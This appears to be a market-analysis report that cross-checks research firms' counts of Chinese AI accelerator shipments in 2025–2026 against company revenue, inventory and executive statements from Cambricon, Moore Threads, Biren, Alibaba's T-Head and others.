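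Around 600,000 of Nvidia's 678,000 units must therefore be something else. They could be weaker cards that the export rules permit, older chips from distributors' stocks, or restricted chips that came through unofficial channels. If many are weak cards, IDC's total overstates Nvidia's computing power as well as that of the Chinese designers. If many are smuggled, adding a separate smuggling estimate to IDC's figure would count them twice. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on the data Huawei could collect.

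TrendForce and IDC differ even more on foreign chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that TrendForce gives foreign suppliers 34 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, compared with 59 percent of cards in IDC's count. If IDC's 1.65 million Chinese cards made up the other 66 percent, foreign companies would have shipped only 850,000 cards, not the 2.36 million IDC counted. TrendForce may be leaving out weaker or unofficial Nvidia cards, or measuring something other than cards.

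The two firms agree more closely on the breakdown of Chinese-made chips. TrendForce attributes 20 percent of the 2025 market, or 30 percent of the Chinese-made part, to chips that Chinese internet companies designed themselves. IDC attributes 23 percent of Chinese cards to T-Head and Kunlunxin combined. TrendForce's share may be higher partly because it includes chips from other internet companies.

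### The narrower count from DIGITIMES

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025 (2.123 million divided by 2.36), just over half of IDC's 1.65 million.

The public summary does not define "high-end". The most natural explanation for the gap is that DIGITIMES excludes inference cards below some level of speed or memory, along with accelerators that do not go into large cloud data centres. Designers other than Huawei probably sell many such cards, but those sales cannot account for the whole gap. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have just over half of the domestic market in 2026. If Huawei's share of the 900,000 was similar in 2025, it shipped roughly 450,000 to 500,000 high-end accelerators, over 300,000 fewer than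 IDC counted.

Whether Huawei sold that many low-end cards depends on which estimate of its better chips is right. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made about 805,000 910B and 910C chips in 2025. That is nearly all of IDC's 812,000, so very few of the cards IDC counted could be weaker ones. In that case, DIGITIMES's count would have to exclude the older 910B or rest on a lower estimate of Huawei's shipments. Bernstein's estimate of 700,000 would allow for about 110,000 weaker cards, and only 350,000 Huawei chips would remain in DIGITIMES's count if it did not treat the 910B as high-end. Timing could also contribute to the difference, because a chip that leaves the factory in December may reach a customer the following year.

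The 2025 totals from IDC and DIGITIMES can therefore both be right only if IDC's includes about 750,000 less powerful cards. That is possible, but then almost half of IDC's Chinese total could not be compared with a count of 910Cs.

### Two checks against company accounts

Cambricon is the easiest company to check because it sells almost nothing except data-centre chips. Epoch AI derives a total of roughly 135,000 cards for 2024 and 2025 from Cambricon's annual report. IDC's count of 116,000 for 2025 is consistent with that total and would leave about 19,000 for 2024.

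The figure for early 2026 also looks reasonable. TrendForce reports that Cambricon's cloud products brought in 5.994 billion yuan in the first half of the year. For 90,000 to 100,000 cards, that is 60,000 to 67,000 yuan each, or about $9,000 to $10,000, a believable price for a chip that ChinaTalk rates at a quarter of an H100. The count therefore agrees with Cambricon's accounts, but IDC may have obtained it from Cambricon, so the match doesn't show that IDC could have found the number independently. It is also little help in judging IDC's figure for T-Head, whose results are not shown separately in Alibaba's accounts.

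The same calculation gives a stranger result for Moore Threads: 25,000 to 35,000 yuan per card, about half of Cambricon's average. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) puts the company's half-year revenue at 1.736 billion yuan, and the calculation divides all of it by 50,000 to 70,000 cards. The true price must be lower still, since the revenue also includes gaming cards and computing clusters with their servers and networking.

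Many of the Moore Threads cards in IDC's figure are probably small ones for graphics, remote desktops or light inference. At Cambricon's average price, Moore Threads' entire revenue would buy only 26,000 to 29,000 cards. The company could also be selling comparable chips very cheaply, but its gross profit was 57 percent of revenue, which makes that less likely. Moore Threads ships almost as many cards as Hygon by IDC's count, but its contribution to China's AI compute could be less than half of what that count suggests.

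### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 percent in 2026, according to Radar Digital, which would bring them to nearly 4.8 million cards. That would require shipments of about 2.75 million in the second half, compared with 2 million in the first. Some evidence points to demand on that scale. TrendForce cites a report that ByteDance, apparently Cambricon's largest customer, has ordered 200,000 Cambricon chips in advance, twice the company's total shipments in the first half.

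If Chinese designers keep at least half of the market, IDC's forecast implies at least 2.4 million Chinese cards in 2026, an increase of 44 percent or more. DIGITIMES forecasts growth of 136 percent. Both forecasts could be right if growth is concentrated in the more powerful products. Unit counts would then understate how fast Chinese-made compute is rising. Because Huawei makes up more than half of DIGITIMES's total, all the other designers combined would account for at most about 1.06 million high-end accelerators.

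IDC also forecasts that China's AI computing capacity will grow by 87.9 percent in 2026, to 2,576.5 exaflops, according to ITBear. That is an increase of about 1,200 exaflops, or 1.2 million H100e if these are 16-bit operations. Spread over 4.8 million cards, it is about 0.25 H100e per card, a third of a 910C. The calculation ignores retired chips and the delay before new ones enter service, but it is further evidence that the total contains many weak cards.

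Most forecasts divide the market between Chinese and foreign companies and give less detail on individual designers. Deng reports that TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall to 21 percent in 2026, while internet companies' own chips rise to 23 percent and other Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, reach 56 percent. Internet companies' chips would then make up 29 percent of Chinese-made supply, almost unchanged from 2025. Bernstein is more pessimistic about Nvidia and expects its share to fall to about 8 percent, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease*. IDC's 34 percent for early 2026 is still far above that.

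Morgan Stanley expects the sharpest change in 2027, when Chinese companies would ship 4.8 million AI chips and China would meet 68 percent of its own demand, up from 45 percent in 2026, according to 东方财富网. It expects that share to reach 95 percent by 2030. If designers other than Huawei kept their half of Chinese shipments, they would sell 2.4 million chips in 2027 alone, twice as many as ChinaTalk counts for all nine of them to date. The forecast depends on China producing more advanced chips and more of its own high-bandwidth memory by then.

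## What the accounts of listed chip designers show

Research firms decide for themselves what counts as a card and rarely publish their methods. Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren are listed companies, so they have to publish their revenue, and an auditor checks the annual figures. Analysts can therefore make a second estimate of how many chips each company sold by dividing its chip revenue by an average selling price.

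Price is usually the least reliable figure in the estimate because few companies publish it. Revenue can also make the estimate too high if it includes the designer's sales of gaming cards, servers or networking equipment.

Nvidia's disclosed shipments offer a check on Epoch AI's method, which estimates the company's chip sales from its revenue and reported prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined total is only about 2 percent too low, but the Blackwell figure is 15 percent too low. Revenue is therefore a better guide to how many chips a company sells than to which ones, even for Nvidia, whose prices and product mix the press and analysts follow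 closely.

### Cambricon's units and price

Cambricon is the best Chinese company for calibrating the method because its 2025 annual report gives unit numbers as well as revenue. The company made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Both numbers include edge chips, which are small, cheap processors for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removed these to isolate the Siyuan 590, the data-centre chip that brings in nearly all of Cambricon's revenue.

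The calculation starts with 2024. Cambricon reported that production grew by 409.84 percent in 2025 and sales by 201.57 percent, which gives the previous year's numbers:

- 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,042 units made in 2024
- 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 ≈ 38,943 units sold in 2024

Independent estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000, almost the same as the production figure. Epoch AI therefore took the 25,042 to be Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 units sold to be edge chips. The rest follows from Cambricon's revenue for each product line:

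- 6.54 million yuan of edge revenue in 2024 ÷ 13,901 ≈ 471 yuan per edge chip
- 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 ÷ 471 ≈ 7,204 edge chips
- 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025

Cambricon's cloud revenue, which covers data-centre chips and servers built around them, was 6.48 billion yuan in 2025. Dividing it by 110,232 units gives an average price of about 58,760 yuan ($8,510). The same calculation for 2024 gives 46,560 yuan.

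The first step is the doubtful one, because the production figure covers every product line and some of those 25,042 units may have been edge chips. This hardly affects the 2025 estimate. If Cambricon had sold only 15,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, the same steps would leave about 105,000 for 2025, at 61,700 yuan each. If it had sold no edge chips in 2025, the estimate would be 117,436, at about 55,200 yuan each. The 2024 price is much less certain, since sales of 15,000 chips would put it at nearly 78,000 yuan and turn the apparent 26 percent price rise into a fall.

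Evidence about Cambricon's customers supports the higher 2024 count. Its largest customer, which most observers take to be ByteDance, accounted for 79.1 percent of that year's revenue. Separate reports say that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which is 80 percent of 25,042. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance got a steep discount in 2024 as the first big buyer of an unproven chip, and that prices rose in 2025 after the United States stopped exports of Nvidia's H20.

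Cambricon still depends on very few buyers. Its five largest customers accounted for 94.6 percent of revenue in 2024 and 88.7 percent in 2025, according to a filing by 云天励飞 (2026), a Chinese company that sells chips and computing services. The average price therefore reflects a handful of negotiations, and a smaller buyer may pay much more. Press reports from September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan for a Siyuan 590. Part of the difference may be tax, because company revenue excludes China's 13 percent value-added tax and quoted prices often include it. Adding the tax raises the average price from 58,760 yuan to about 66,400.

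At the 2025 price, the revenue that Global Times reports for Cambricon in the first half of 2026 corresponds to sales of about 102,000 chips. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon aimed to sell 500,000 chips in 2026, which would bring in about 29 billion yuan at that price. To reach that target, Cambricon would have to sell nearly 400,000 chips in the second half of the year, about four times as many as in the first.

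### Moore Threads

Moore Threads (摩尔线程) has no comparable unit figure. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), puts 2025 revenue at 1.506 billion yuan, up from 438 million in 2024 and 124 million in 2023. The report divides 2025 revenue into three lines. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold.

| Product line | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | Share of revenue | Gross margin |
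|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud products | 1,461.0 | 97.0% | 70.3% |
| Edge and personal devices | 25.5 | 1.7% | 40.0% |
| Other | 19.1 | 1.3% | negative |

The second line contains gaming and workstation cards, a laptop, and small modules for robots and drones. Moore Threads became known in China for its gaming cards, but they now bring in almost no revenue. Even at an assumed price of 2,000 yuan each, the line's 25.5 million yuan would cover fewer than 13,000 items. The "other" line is mostly sales of surplus raw materials. Consumer products therefore have little effect on an estimate based on revenue.

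The cloud line is harder to interpret because the annual report gives a single revenue figure for several kinds of product. The MTT S5000 is the company's main chip for training and running AI models. The older S3000 also goes into data centres, but customers use it largely for remote desktops and rendering graphics. Moore Threads also sells complete servers, as well as whole clusters under the name KUAE, for which it buys the servers and networking equipment from other companies.

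The most recent breakdown is for 2024. Global Neighbours' *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* reports that clusters brought in 184 million yuan that year, more than 42 percent of sales, and that Moore Threads rolled out a 10,000-card cluster by the end of the year. The company can't have sold one that year at a normal price, since 184 million yuan for 10,000 cards would be 18,400 yuan per card, including servers and networking. The rollout was more likely a product launch. By the time of its 2025 annual report, Moore Threads said that a cluster of about that size, built from S5000s, was in service, but did not say who owned it.

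The annual report's table on the production and sale of cards gives only the ratio of sales to production. According to the table, Moore Threads sold 65.57 percent as many cards as it made in 2025, almost ten percentage points more than the year before. That ratio may be a copying error, because the company's overall gross margin was also 65.57 percent, and the margin matches the revenue and costs elsewhere in the report. If the ratio is right, Moore Threads made about three cards for every two it sold.

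#### Customers and timing

Five customers supplied 91.4 percent of Moore Threads' revenue in 2025. The report does not name them, but it shows that the second, fourth and fifth largest spent 397 million, 191 million and 133 million yuan. All five spent 1.375 billion yuan in total, which leaves 654 million for the first and third combined. The first spent at least as much as the second, and the third at least as much as the fourth, so the largest customer spent between 397 million and 463 million yuan, or 26 to 31 percent of revenue.

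The second, fourth and fifth customers were new to the top five, and together they accounted for nearly half of the year's revenue. So Moore Threads had found several large buyers by 2025, whereas Cambricon had depended on one in 2024. But each of these buyers could change the year's result by choosing a different supplier or taking delivery a few weeks later.

Moore Threads' quarterly revenue depends heavily on delivery dates. It was 413 million yuan in the second quarter of 2025, 83 million in the third and 721 million in the fourth. Customers' use of AI chips cannot have swung that much, and the pattern fits a company that records revenue from a few large projects as each is completed. Moore Threads says in its annual report that advance payments from customers fell from 173 million to 22 million yuan during the year, mainly because it had delivered a major project. An estimate of its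 sales should therefore cover at least half a year.

Moore Threads' revenue kept growing in 2026. First-quarter revenue was 738 million yuan, up 155 percent on a year earlier (摩尔线程, 2026). In July the company forecast 1.65 to 1.75 billion yuan for the first half, according to *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026). The actual figure was 1.736 billion, up 147 percent and more than in the whole of 2025. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about 1 billion yuan, the highest of any quarter so far.

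Gross profit grew by 104 percent, more slowly than revenue, which implies that the gross margin fell from 69 percent in the first half of 2025 to 57 percent a year later. Moore Threads attributes part of the revenue growth to its clusters, and servers bought from other companies usually earn a lower margin than a company's own chips. If clusters are the reason for the lower margin, the number of chips sold grew more slowly than revenue. Price cuts or more expensive memory would also lower the margin. If price cuts are the reason, the number of chips sold grew faster than revenue.

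### Biren

Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $183.9 million, up 1,998 percent from a year earlier, according to figures from the market researcher Jon Peddie Research, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*. The growth rate is so high because Biren sold only about $8.7 million worth of products in the first half of 2025.

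Biren's sales rose sharply in the second half of 2025. Revenue for the whole year was $154.2 million, so the second half must have brought in about $145.5 million. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 26 percent higher than in those six months. Moore Threads grew faster over the same period, with revenue more than doubling from 804 million to 1.736 billion yuan. Biren's almost 2,000 percent growth figure is due more to weak sales in early 2025 than to its present pace.

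Early 2025 may also have been unusually weak for Biren. Global Times reports that Biren's revenue grew by 207 percent in 2025, which implies about $50 million in 2024, almost six times the figure for the first half of 2025. Like Moore Threads, Biren probably had a few large orders spread unevenly over time.

Tom's Hardware names three high-end Biren products, the BR106, BR110 and BR166, but doesn't give their prices or the revenue from each. It also says Biren is developing systems that fill a rack. If Biren already sells many complete servers, some of its revenue comes from other companies' parts.

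Biren's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 42.7 percent, well below Moore Threads' 57 percent, but the two companies had similar costs. Biren's revenue was 1.24 billion yuan at the exchange rate Global Times uses, about 6.75 yuan to the dollar, and its cost of goods sold was about 710 million yuan. Moore Threads' cost of goods sold was about 750 million. If a card costs both companies about the same to produce, they may have sold similar numbers of cards, although Moore Threads' revenue was 40 percent higher.

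### How many chips the revenue could buy

Neither company publishes its prices, so any count of their chips has to use another chip's price. The table divides all of each company's revenue for the first half of 2026 by each of four possible prices. The last is Epoch AI's average price for Nvidia's H20 in 2025, about $11,400. It is a reasonable guide to what Chinese buyers would pay for a chip of this class with mature software.

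| Assumed price per chip | Moore Threads | Biren |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30,000 yuan | 57,900 | 41,400 |
| 46,560 yuan (Cambricon, 2024) | 37,300 | 26,700 |
| 58,760 yuan (Cambricon, 2025) | 29,500 | 21,100 |
| 77,000 yuan (Nvidia H20, 2025) | 22,500 | 16,100 |

At Cambricon's 2025 price, Moore Threads could have sold at most about 30,000 chips and Biren about 21,000, even if all their revenue came from chips. They could have sold more if their average prices were lower.

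Moore Threads' main chip, the S5000, is unlikely to sell for as little as 30,000 yuan. At that price and a gross margin of 57 percent, the company could spend about 12,900 yuan on producing each card. Epoch AI puts the usual cost of high-bandwidth memory at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the S5000's 80 gigabytes would cost roughly 5,400 to 10,800 yuan, and a Chinese company under export controls may well pay more. That would leave between 2,100 and 7,500 yuan for the processor, packaging, circuit board and assembly. Spending 7,500 yuan on these might just be possible, but it would be very cheap for a large chip from a Chinese foundry. IDC's count implies an average price of about 30,000 yuan, which is more plausible if Moore Threads sold many S3000s or other simple cards alongside its S5000s.

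Server sales, however, would lower the estimate, because part of that revenue pays for equipment other than the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s sold for about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. If clusters still made up 42 percent of Moore Threads' revenue and carried the same premium, about 200 million yuan of the half-year's revenue would have gone to other equipment, and the chip count at Cambricon's price would fall from 29,500 to about 26,000. If all of the revenue came from clusters, the count would fall to about 21,000.

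The true premium for Chinese chips is probably higher. In the H100 server, the other parts cost roughly $9,000 per chip, which is more than the price of a Siyuan 590. A server with cheaper accelerators can use cheaper parts, but it still needs general-purpose processors, ordinary memory, power supplies and a chassis. However, Cambricon's average price of 58,760 yuan includes some complete servers, so it already contains part of the correction. A range of 20,000 to 30,000 data-centre chips seems reasonable for Moore Threads, and about 15,000 to 21,000 for Biren. Biren's price is less certain because little is public about what it sells.

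#### Sales since mid-2025

The same method shows how quickly the older counts have gone out of date. At Cambricon's 2024 price for 2023 and 2024, and its 2025 price after that, Moore Threads' total revenue from January 2023 to June 2025 would buy about 24,000 chips, very close to the 25,000 that ChinaTalk counts up to about the same date. Moore Threads' revenue over the following 12 months was 2.54 billion yuan, enough for another 43,000 chips.

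Biren's revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 was about $329 million. At Cambricon's price per chip, that is 38,000 chips, about three times the 12,000 in ChinaTalk's count. Together the two companies may have sold about 81,000 chips in one year, compared with the 37,000 ChinaTalk counts over their whole history.

Biren and Moore Threads are both still much smaller than Cambricon, but the gap is closing. Their combined revenue was about 40 percent of Cambricon's in 2025 and about 50 percent in the first half of 2026, so there is less reason to leave them out of a 2026 total that includes Cambricon. They are still a small part of the whole market. If their chips sold at Cambricon's price, they sold about 51,000 in the half-year, or 5 percent of the roughly one million Chinese cards that IDC counts.

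### Chips that never appear in revenue

Revenue misses chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Cambricon made only about 10,200 more units than it sold in 2025, but the difference could be large for Moore Threads. At the end of 2025, Moore Threads held inventory worth 1.332 billion yuan, twice as much as a year earlier. Companies normally record inventory at cost, and the goods Moore Threads sold in 2025 had cost it only 518 million yuan, so it had enough material in stock for about two and a half years at that rate of sales.

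If an average card sells for 58,760 yuan at a 57 percent margin, it costs about 25,300 yuan to produce, and the inventory of 1.332 billion yuan would equal roughly 53,000 finished cards. But much of the stock may be wafers, memory and servers waiting for assembly, and some may be for products that no longer sell well. The company says it built up stock to meet demand and protect itself against supply problems.

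Moore Threads' other spending supports the same conclusion. In 2025 it bought 1.41 billion yuan of goods and services from its five largest suppliers. That was 63.8 percent of its purchases, so it bought about 2.2 billion yuan in total, more than four times the cost of what it sold. By the end of the year it had also paid suppliers 1.78 billion yuan for goods and services it had not yet received, three times as much as a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026 its operations used another 1.49 billion yuan of cash, although it reported a small profit.

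Moore Threads could afford these purchases because it had just listed in Shanghai and, in 2025, raised 9 billion yuan from share sales and loans, after repayments. The purchases suggest that its sales could rise sharply in late 2026 and 2027. They are weaker evidence that China's total output will increase, because the wafers and memory it has reserved might otherwise have gone to another Chinese designer.

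Companies also keep some of their chips. Moore Threads' fixed assets, which are the buildings and equipment it uses itself, grew from 125 million to 431 million yuan in 2025, mainly because it fitted out machine rooms with test equipment. If that equipment includes its own accelerators, they add to China's computing power without producing revenue. The amount is too small to change the estimate much. The entire increase would equal about 12,000 cards at a production cost of 25,300 yuan each, and most of it probably went to servers and other hardware.

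Chips that customers have bought but not switched on cause the opposite error. Distributors, which may hold cards in a warehouse, accounted for 27 percent of Moore Threads' 2025 revenue. The company earned 48 percent of the year's revenue in the fourth quarter, so many of the cards sold in 2025 probably didn't start work until 2026. This error can be as large as the uncertainty about the price when estimating how many chips are operating at the end of a year.

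### Hygon, MetaX, Enflame and Kunlunxin

Revenue is a weaker guide to the remaining designers. The figures below come from Cao (Hygon) and Global Times (MetaX and Enflame). The last column assumes that all revenue came from chips sold at Cambricon's 2025 price.

| Designer | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Chips at 58,760 yuan |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hygon | 8.5–9.3 billion yuan, first half of 2026 (forecast) | 56–70% | 145,000–158,000 |
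| MetaX | 562 million yuan, first quarter of 2026 | 75% | 9,600 |
| Enflame | First half of 2026 about equal to all of 2025 (forecast) | 259–289% | – |

Hygon's figure is far too high as an estimate of AI chips because its revenue forecast doesn't separate them from server processors. IDC counts 50,000 to 70,000 Hygon accelerators in the same half-year. At Cambricon's price, they would bring in 2.9 to 4.1 billion yuan, or between a third and a half of Hygon's revenue. That share is plausible for a company with two large product lines, so the forecast is consistent with IDC's count but doesn't confirm it.

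MetaX sells mainly data-centre GPUs, so its revenue is easier to use. The 9,600 chips are well below the roughly 16,500 per quarter implied by IDC's 2025 count. The two figures would match if MetaX charged about 34,000 yuan per card on average. As with Moore Threads, either its typical card is cheaper and probably weaker than Cambricon's, or IDC's count is too high. MetaX began volume sales of a newer chip, the C600, in 2026, which may raise its average price.

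Enflame's forecast resembles Biren's results. If Enflame's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.6 to 3.9 times that of a year earlier, and equal to its revenue for all of 2025, then nearly three-quarters of its 2025 sales came in the second half. Revenue grew only about 35 to 39 percent from that half to the next. Enflame's first-quarter growth rate of 1,475 percent also reflects a very weak start to 2025.

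The method works worst for Kunlunxin, because Baidu's group accounts exclude Kunlunxin's chip sales to Baidu's own cloud. Estimates for Kunlunxin therefore depend on unit counts from firms such as IDC. So do estimates for Iluvatar CoreX, which is also missing from the table.

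## What Alibaba says about its chips

T-Head publishes no accounts of its own, so most of what outsiders know about its chip volumes comes from Alibaba's executives and press releases, nearly all of it from 2026. T-Head kept a low profile for years after its founding in 2018 and gave few clues about its technology, according to *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

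On a call with analysts on 19 March 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the most important figure, saying that T-Head had shipped a cumulative 470,000 AI chips by February. He also said that more than 60 percent of its chips served external customers and that over 400 companies used them. The transcript, *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, has two versions of this passage with different punctuation. In one, T-Head shipped all 470,000 chips "in real-world business deployments through Alibaba Cloud". In the other, that phrase begins the next sentence and applies only to the 60 percent. The second version is safer to use because it doesn't imply that every chip is in Alibaba's own cloud.

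Wu gave the 470,000 figure only in spoken remarks. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), released the same day, says that T-Head had brought its GPU "into production at scale" but gives no count. The figure is probably true as Wu stated it, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong and an executive who invented a shipment figure would be taking a serious legal risk. ChinaTalk uses the same number for Alibaba but almost certainly took it from Wu, so it is not independent confirmation.

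On 13 May, Alibaba (2026) said that over 100,000 Zhenwu PPUs were running on its public cloud and supporting more than 30 carmakers and autonomous driving companies. Zhenwu is T-Head's brand of AI accelerator, and PPU is its name for this kind of processor. In August, Alibaba reported in its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) that more than 650 external customers in over 20 industries had used Zhenwu chips through its cloud.

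Customer counts are a poor guide to volume, because a firm that rents one card for an afternoon counts the same as one that rents thousands for a year. Customer numbers rose about 60 percent between March and August, although T-Head's shipments were flat by IDC's count.

### What the 470,000 includes

Wu said "AI chips" but did not name a model. That wording presumably excludes the general-purpose processors, storage chips and networking chips that T-Head also designs. It would include the Hanguang 800, an inference chip that T-Head announced in 2019, years before the Zhenwu range.

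IDC's figures give a rough idea of how many older chips there might be. IDC counts 265,000 T-Head cards in 2025 and 133,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 22,000 a month:

- 265,000 + (2 × 22,000) = 309,000 cards from January 2025 to February 2026
- 470,000 − 309,000 = 161,000 chips before 2025

Wu and IDC can therefore both be right if T-Head shipped about 161,000 AI chips before 2025. Some of these could be early Zhenwu chips, which Alibaba may have used internally long before it advertised them, and the rest would be older inference chips. IDC may instead be missing some of the chips Alibaba installs in its own data centres, in which case its figure for 2025 is too low and more of the 470,000 chips are recent.

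ChinaTalk uses a single performance rating for all 470,000 chips, which is unlikely to be right if a third of them are from before 2025. Wu's total also counts every chip shipped, so it may include some of the oldest chips that have since been switched off. The two sources are more useful for recent chips. Adding shipments for March to June at IDC's monthly rate brings T-Head's cumulative total to about 559,000 by mid-2026, of which 398,000 date from 2025 or later.

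The figure from May is harder to reconcile. If external customers use 60 percent of 470,000 chips, they use at least 282,000, yet Alibaba counted only "over 100,000" Zhenwus on its public cloud. The other 180,000 or so must be elsewhere. Some may be in private clouds that Alibaba runs for a single customer, and Alibaba may have sold others outright. Its latest results list revenue from "computing equipment solutions" separately, so it does sell hardware to outsiders, but it doesn't disclose whose chips are inside. Alibaba's sentence can also be read as counting only the chips that the carmakers use.

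Older chips would account for part of the gap. If Wu's 60 percent applies only to the 309,000 chips shipped since January 2025, external customers use about 185,000, which leaves 85,000 unexplained instead of 182,000. The statements are easier to reconcile if the 470,000 includes many chips that are not Zhenwus, but Alibaba has not confirmed this.

The 60 percent figure was a share of T-Head's chips in March but a share of its "compute capacity" in May. The two shares would differ if external customers tend to get the newer chips. Alibaba also has not defined an external customer in this context. Its definition for cloud revenue excludes only subsidiaries that it consolidates in its accounts. If the same definition applies here, companies in which Alibaba holds a minority stake, such as the payments group Ant, count as external customers.

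### What 10 billion yuan implies

T-Head's annualised revenue had passed 10 billion yuan by early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba’s T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline*, which cites EE Times China. The figure also appears in an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 36% as AI Strategy Pays Off* (2026). Wu did not mention it in his prepared remarks in March, so it is less certain than the shipment count. An annualised figure is normally revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year.

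The 10 billion yuan is revenue for one year, while the 470,000 chips cover several years, so dividing one by the other would give the wrong revenue per chip. The right number of chips to divide by depends on what the revenue includes.

| If the 10 billion yuan is | Divide by | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales of all T-Head's AI chips | 265,000 chips shipped in a year | 37,700 yuan per chip |
| Sales for outside customers only | 159,000 chips (60 percent) | 62,900 yuan per chip |
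| Rent from outside customers | 282,000 chips installed | 35,500 yuan per chip per year |

The first reading is the most natural, and it implies an average price of about $5,500 a chip, around two-thirds of Cambricon's 2025 average and half the price of an Nvidia H20. That looks low for the Zhenwu 810E, T-Head's main chip at the time, which EE Times China compares to the H20. But Alibaba is both T-Head's parent and its biggest customer, so it can set whatever price suits the group, and a price close to production cost wouldn't be surprising. The average may also include cheaper inference cards.

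On the second reading, T-Head charges slightly more than Cambricon, which would be plausible for a chip sold on the open market. The third reading works out at about 4 yuan an hour, which could not be used to work out the chip's price. On all three readings, any revenue from T-Head's networking chips or general-purpose processors would mean that less came from its accelerators.

None of these results is absurd, so the revenue figure is compatible with IDC's count, but it cannot confirm it. If T-Head had shipped 400,000 accelerators in a year, the same revenue would imply a price of 25,000 yuan each, and an outsider could not rule that out as an internal price.

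### From the 810E to the V900

Alibaba now describes its accelerators as a series with roughly one new model a year.

| Chip | Status |
|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | On T-Head's website since January 2026 |
| Zhenwu M890 | Introduced in May 2026, in large-scale sale by August |
| Zhenwu V900 | Announced in September 2026, mass production planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| Zhenwu J900 | Mass production planned for 2028 |

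The 810E was still in demand in the spring. TrendForce reports that Alibaba Cloud announced in March that it would raise the price of renting 810E computing power by 5 to 34 percent from 18 April, citing a worldwide surge in AI demand and higher supply costs. The company would be unlikely to raise prices if many of these chips were idle.

News from August seems to contradict the dates for the M890. TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out* (2026) reported that T-Head's "second-generation" chip would reach tape-out and production in the second half of 2026. Tape-out is the point at which a designer sends a finished design to the foundry, so no chips for sale exist before it. Yet the same article mentions that Alibaba was already selling M890 supernodes at scale. (A supernode is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine.)

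The second-generation chip is most likely the V900. 凤凰网科技's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正使用自研芯片训练下一款新模型* (2026) reports that in November Wu presented a plan for three generations of T-Head GPUs, with the M890 in 2026, the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028. The timing also fits, because a chip taped out in late 2026 could not go on general sale before 2027. Alibaba also expected the second-generation chip to be able to train large models, a capability Wu later promised for early 2027. Alibaba has not said outright that they are the same chip, but there is no reason to doubt that customers could use the M890 in August.

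The V900 therefore adds practically nothing to China's computing power in 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the chip has three times the M890's computing performance, so it could matter a great deal in 2027 even if T-Head sold no more units than before. But the schedule is tight, because designers often need most of a year after tape-out to test the first chips, fix faults and build up production. A delay of one or two quarters would be ordinary and would move much of the expected gain into the second half of 2027.

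Alibaba also says it can link up to 500,000 V900 cards in one cluster. That figure is the most the network design supports, not the number of cards ordered. It is more than the total number of AI chips T-Head had shipped by February.

### The November results and forecast

In July to September 2026, revenue at the Alibaba division that contains its cloud business and T-Head rose 53 percent to 60.97 billion yuan, and revenue from external customers rose 64 percent, according to Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026). 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026) reports that AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of this. That is about twice the quarterly rate Alibaba gave in May.

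T-Head's shipments may not have doubled as well, because AI revenue can grow for other reasons. Alibaba has raised prices, it buys chips from other companies, and it may be using its existing chips more fully. In the first half of the year, AI revenue rose quickly while IDC's count for T-Head stayed flat.

Wu's forecast on the analyst call of 19 November was more cautious. He expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent in the financial year that starts in April 2027, then by more than 50 percent again in the second half of 2028, as supplies of domestic computing power increase, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Demand seems sufficient, since Wu also predicted that 2027 and 2028 would be the two tightest years for computing power in China, according to 陈's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年* (2026) in the National Business Daily.

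In September Alibaba set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Wu said in November that the company might lower this because governments in several regions had changed their policies on computing power, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, an investment newsletter, links the change to the new US licensing rule for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and reports that Wu expected the rule to affect the next year's products and services.

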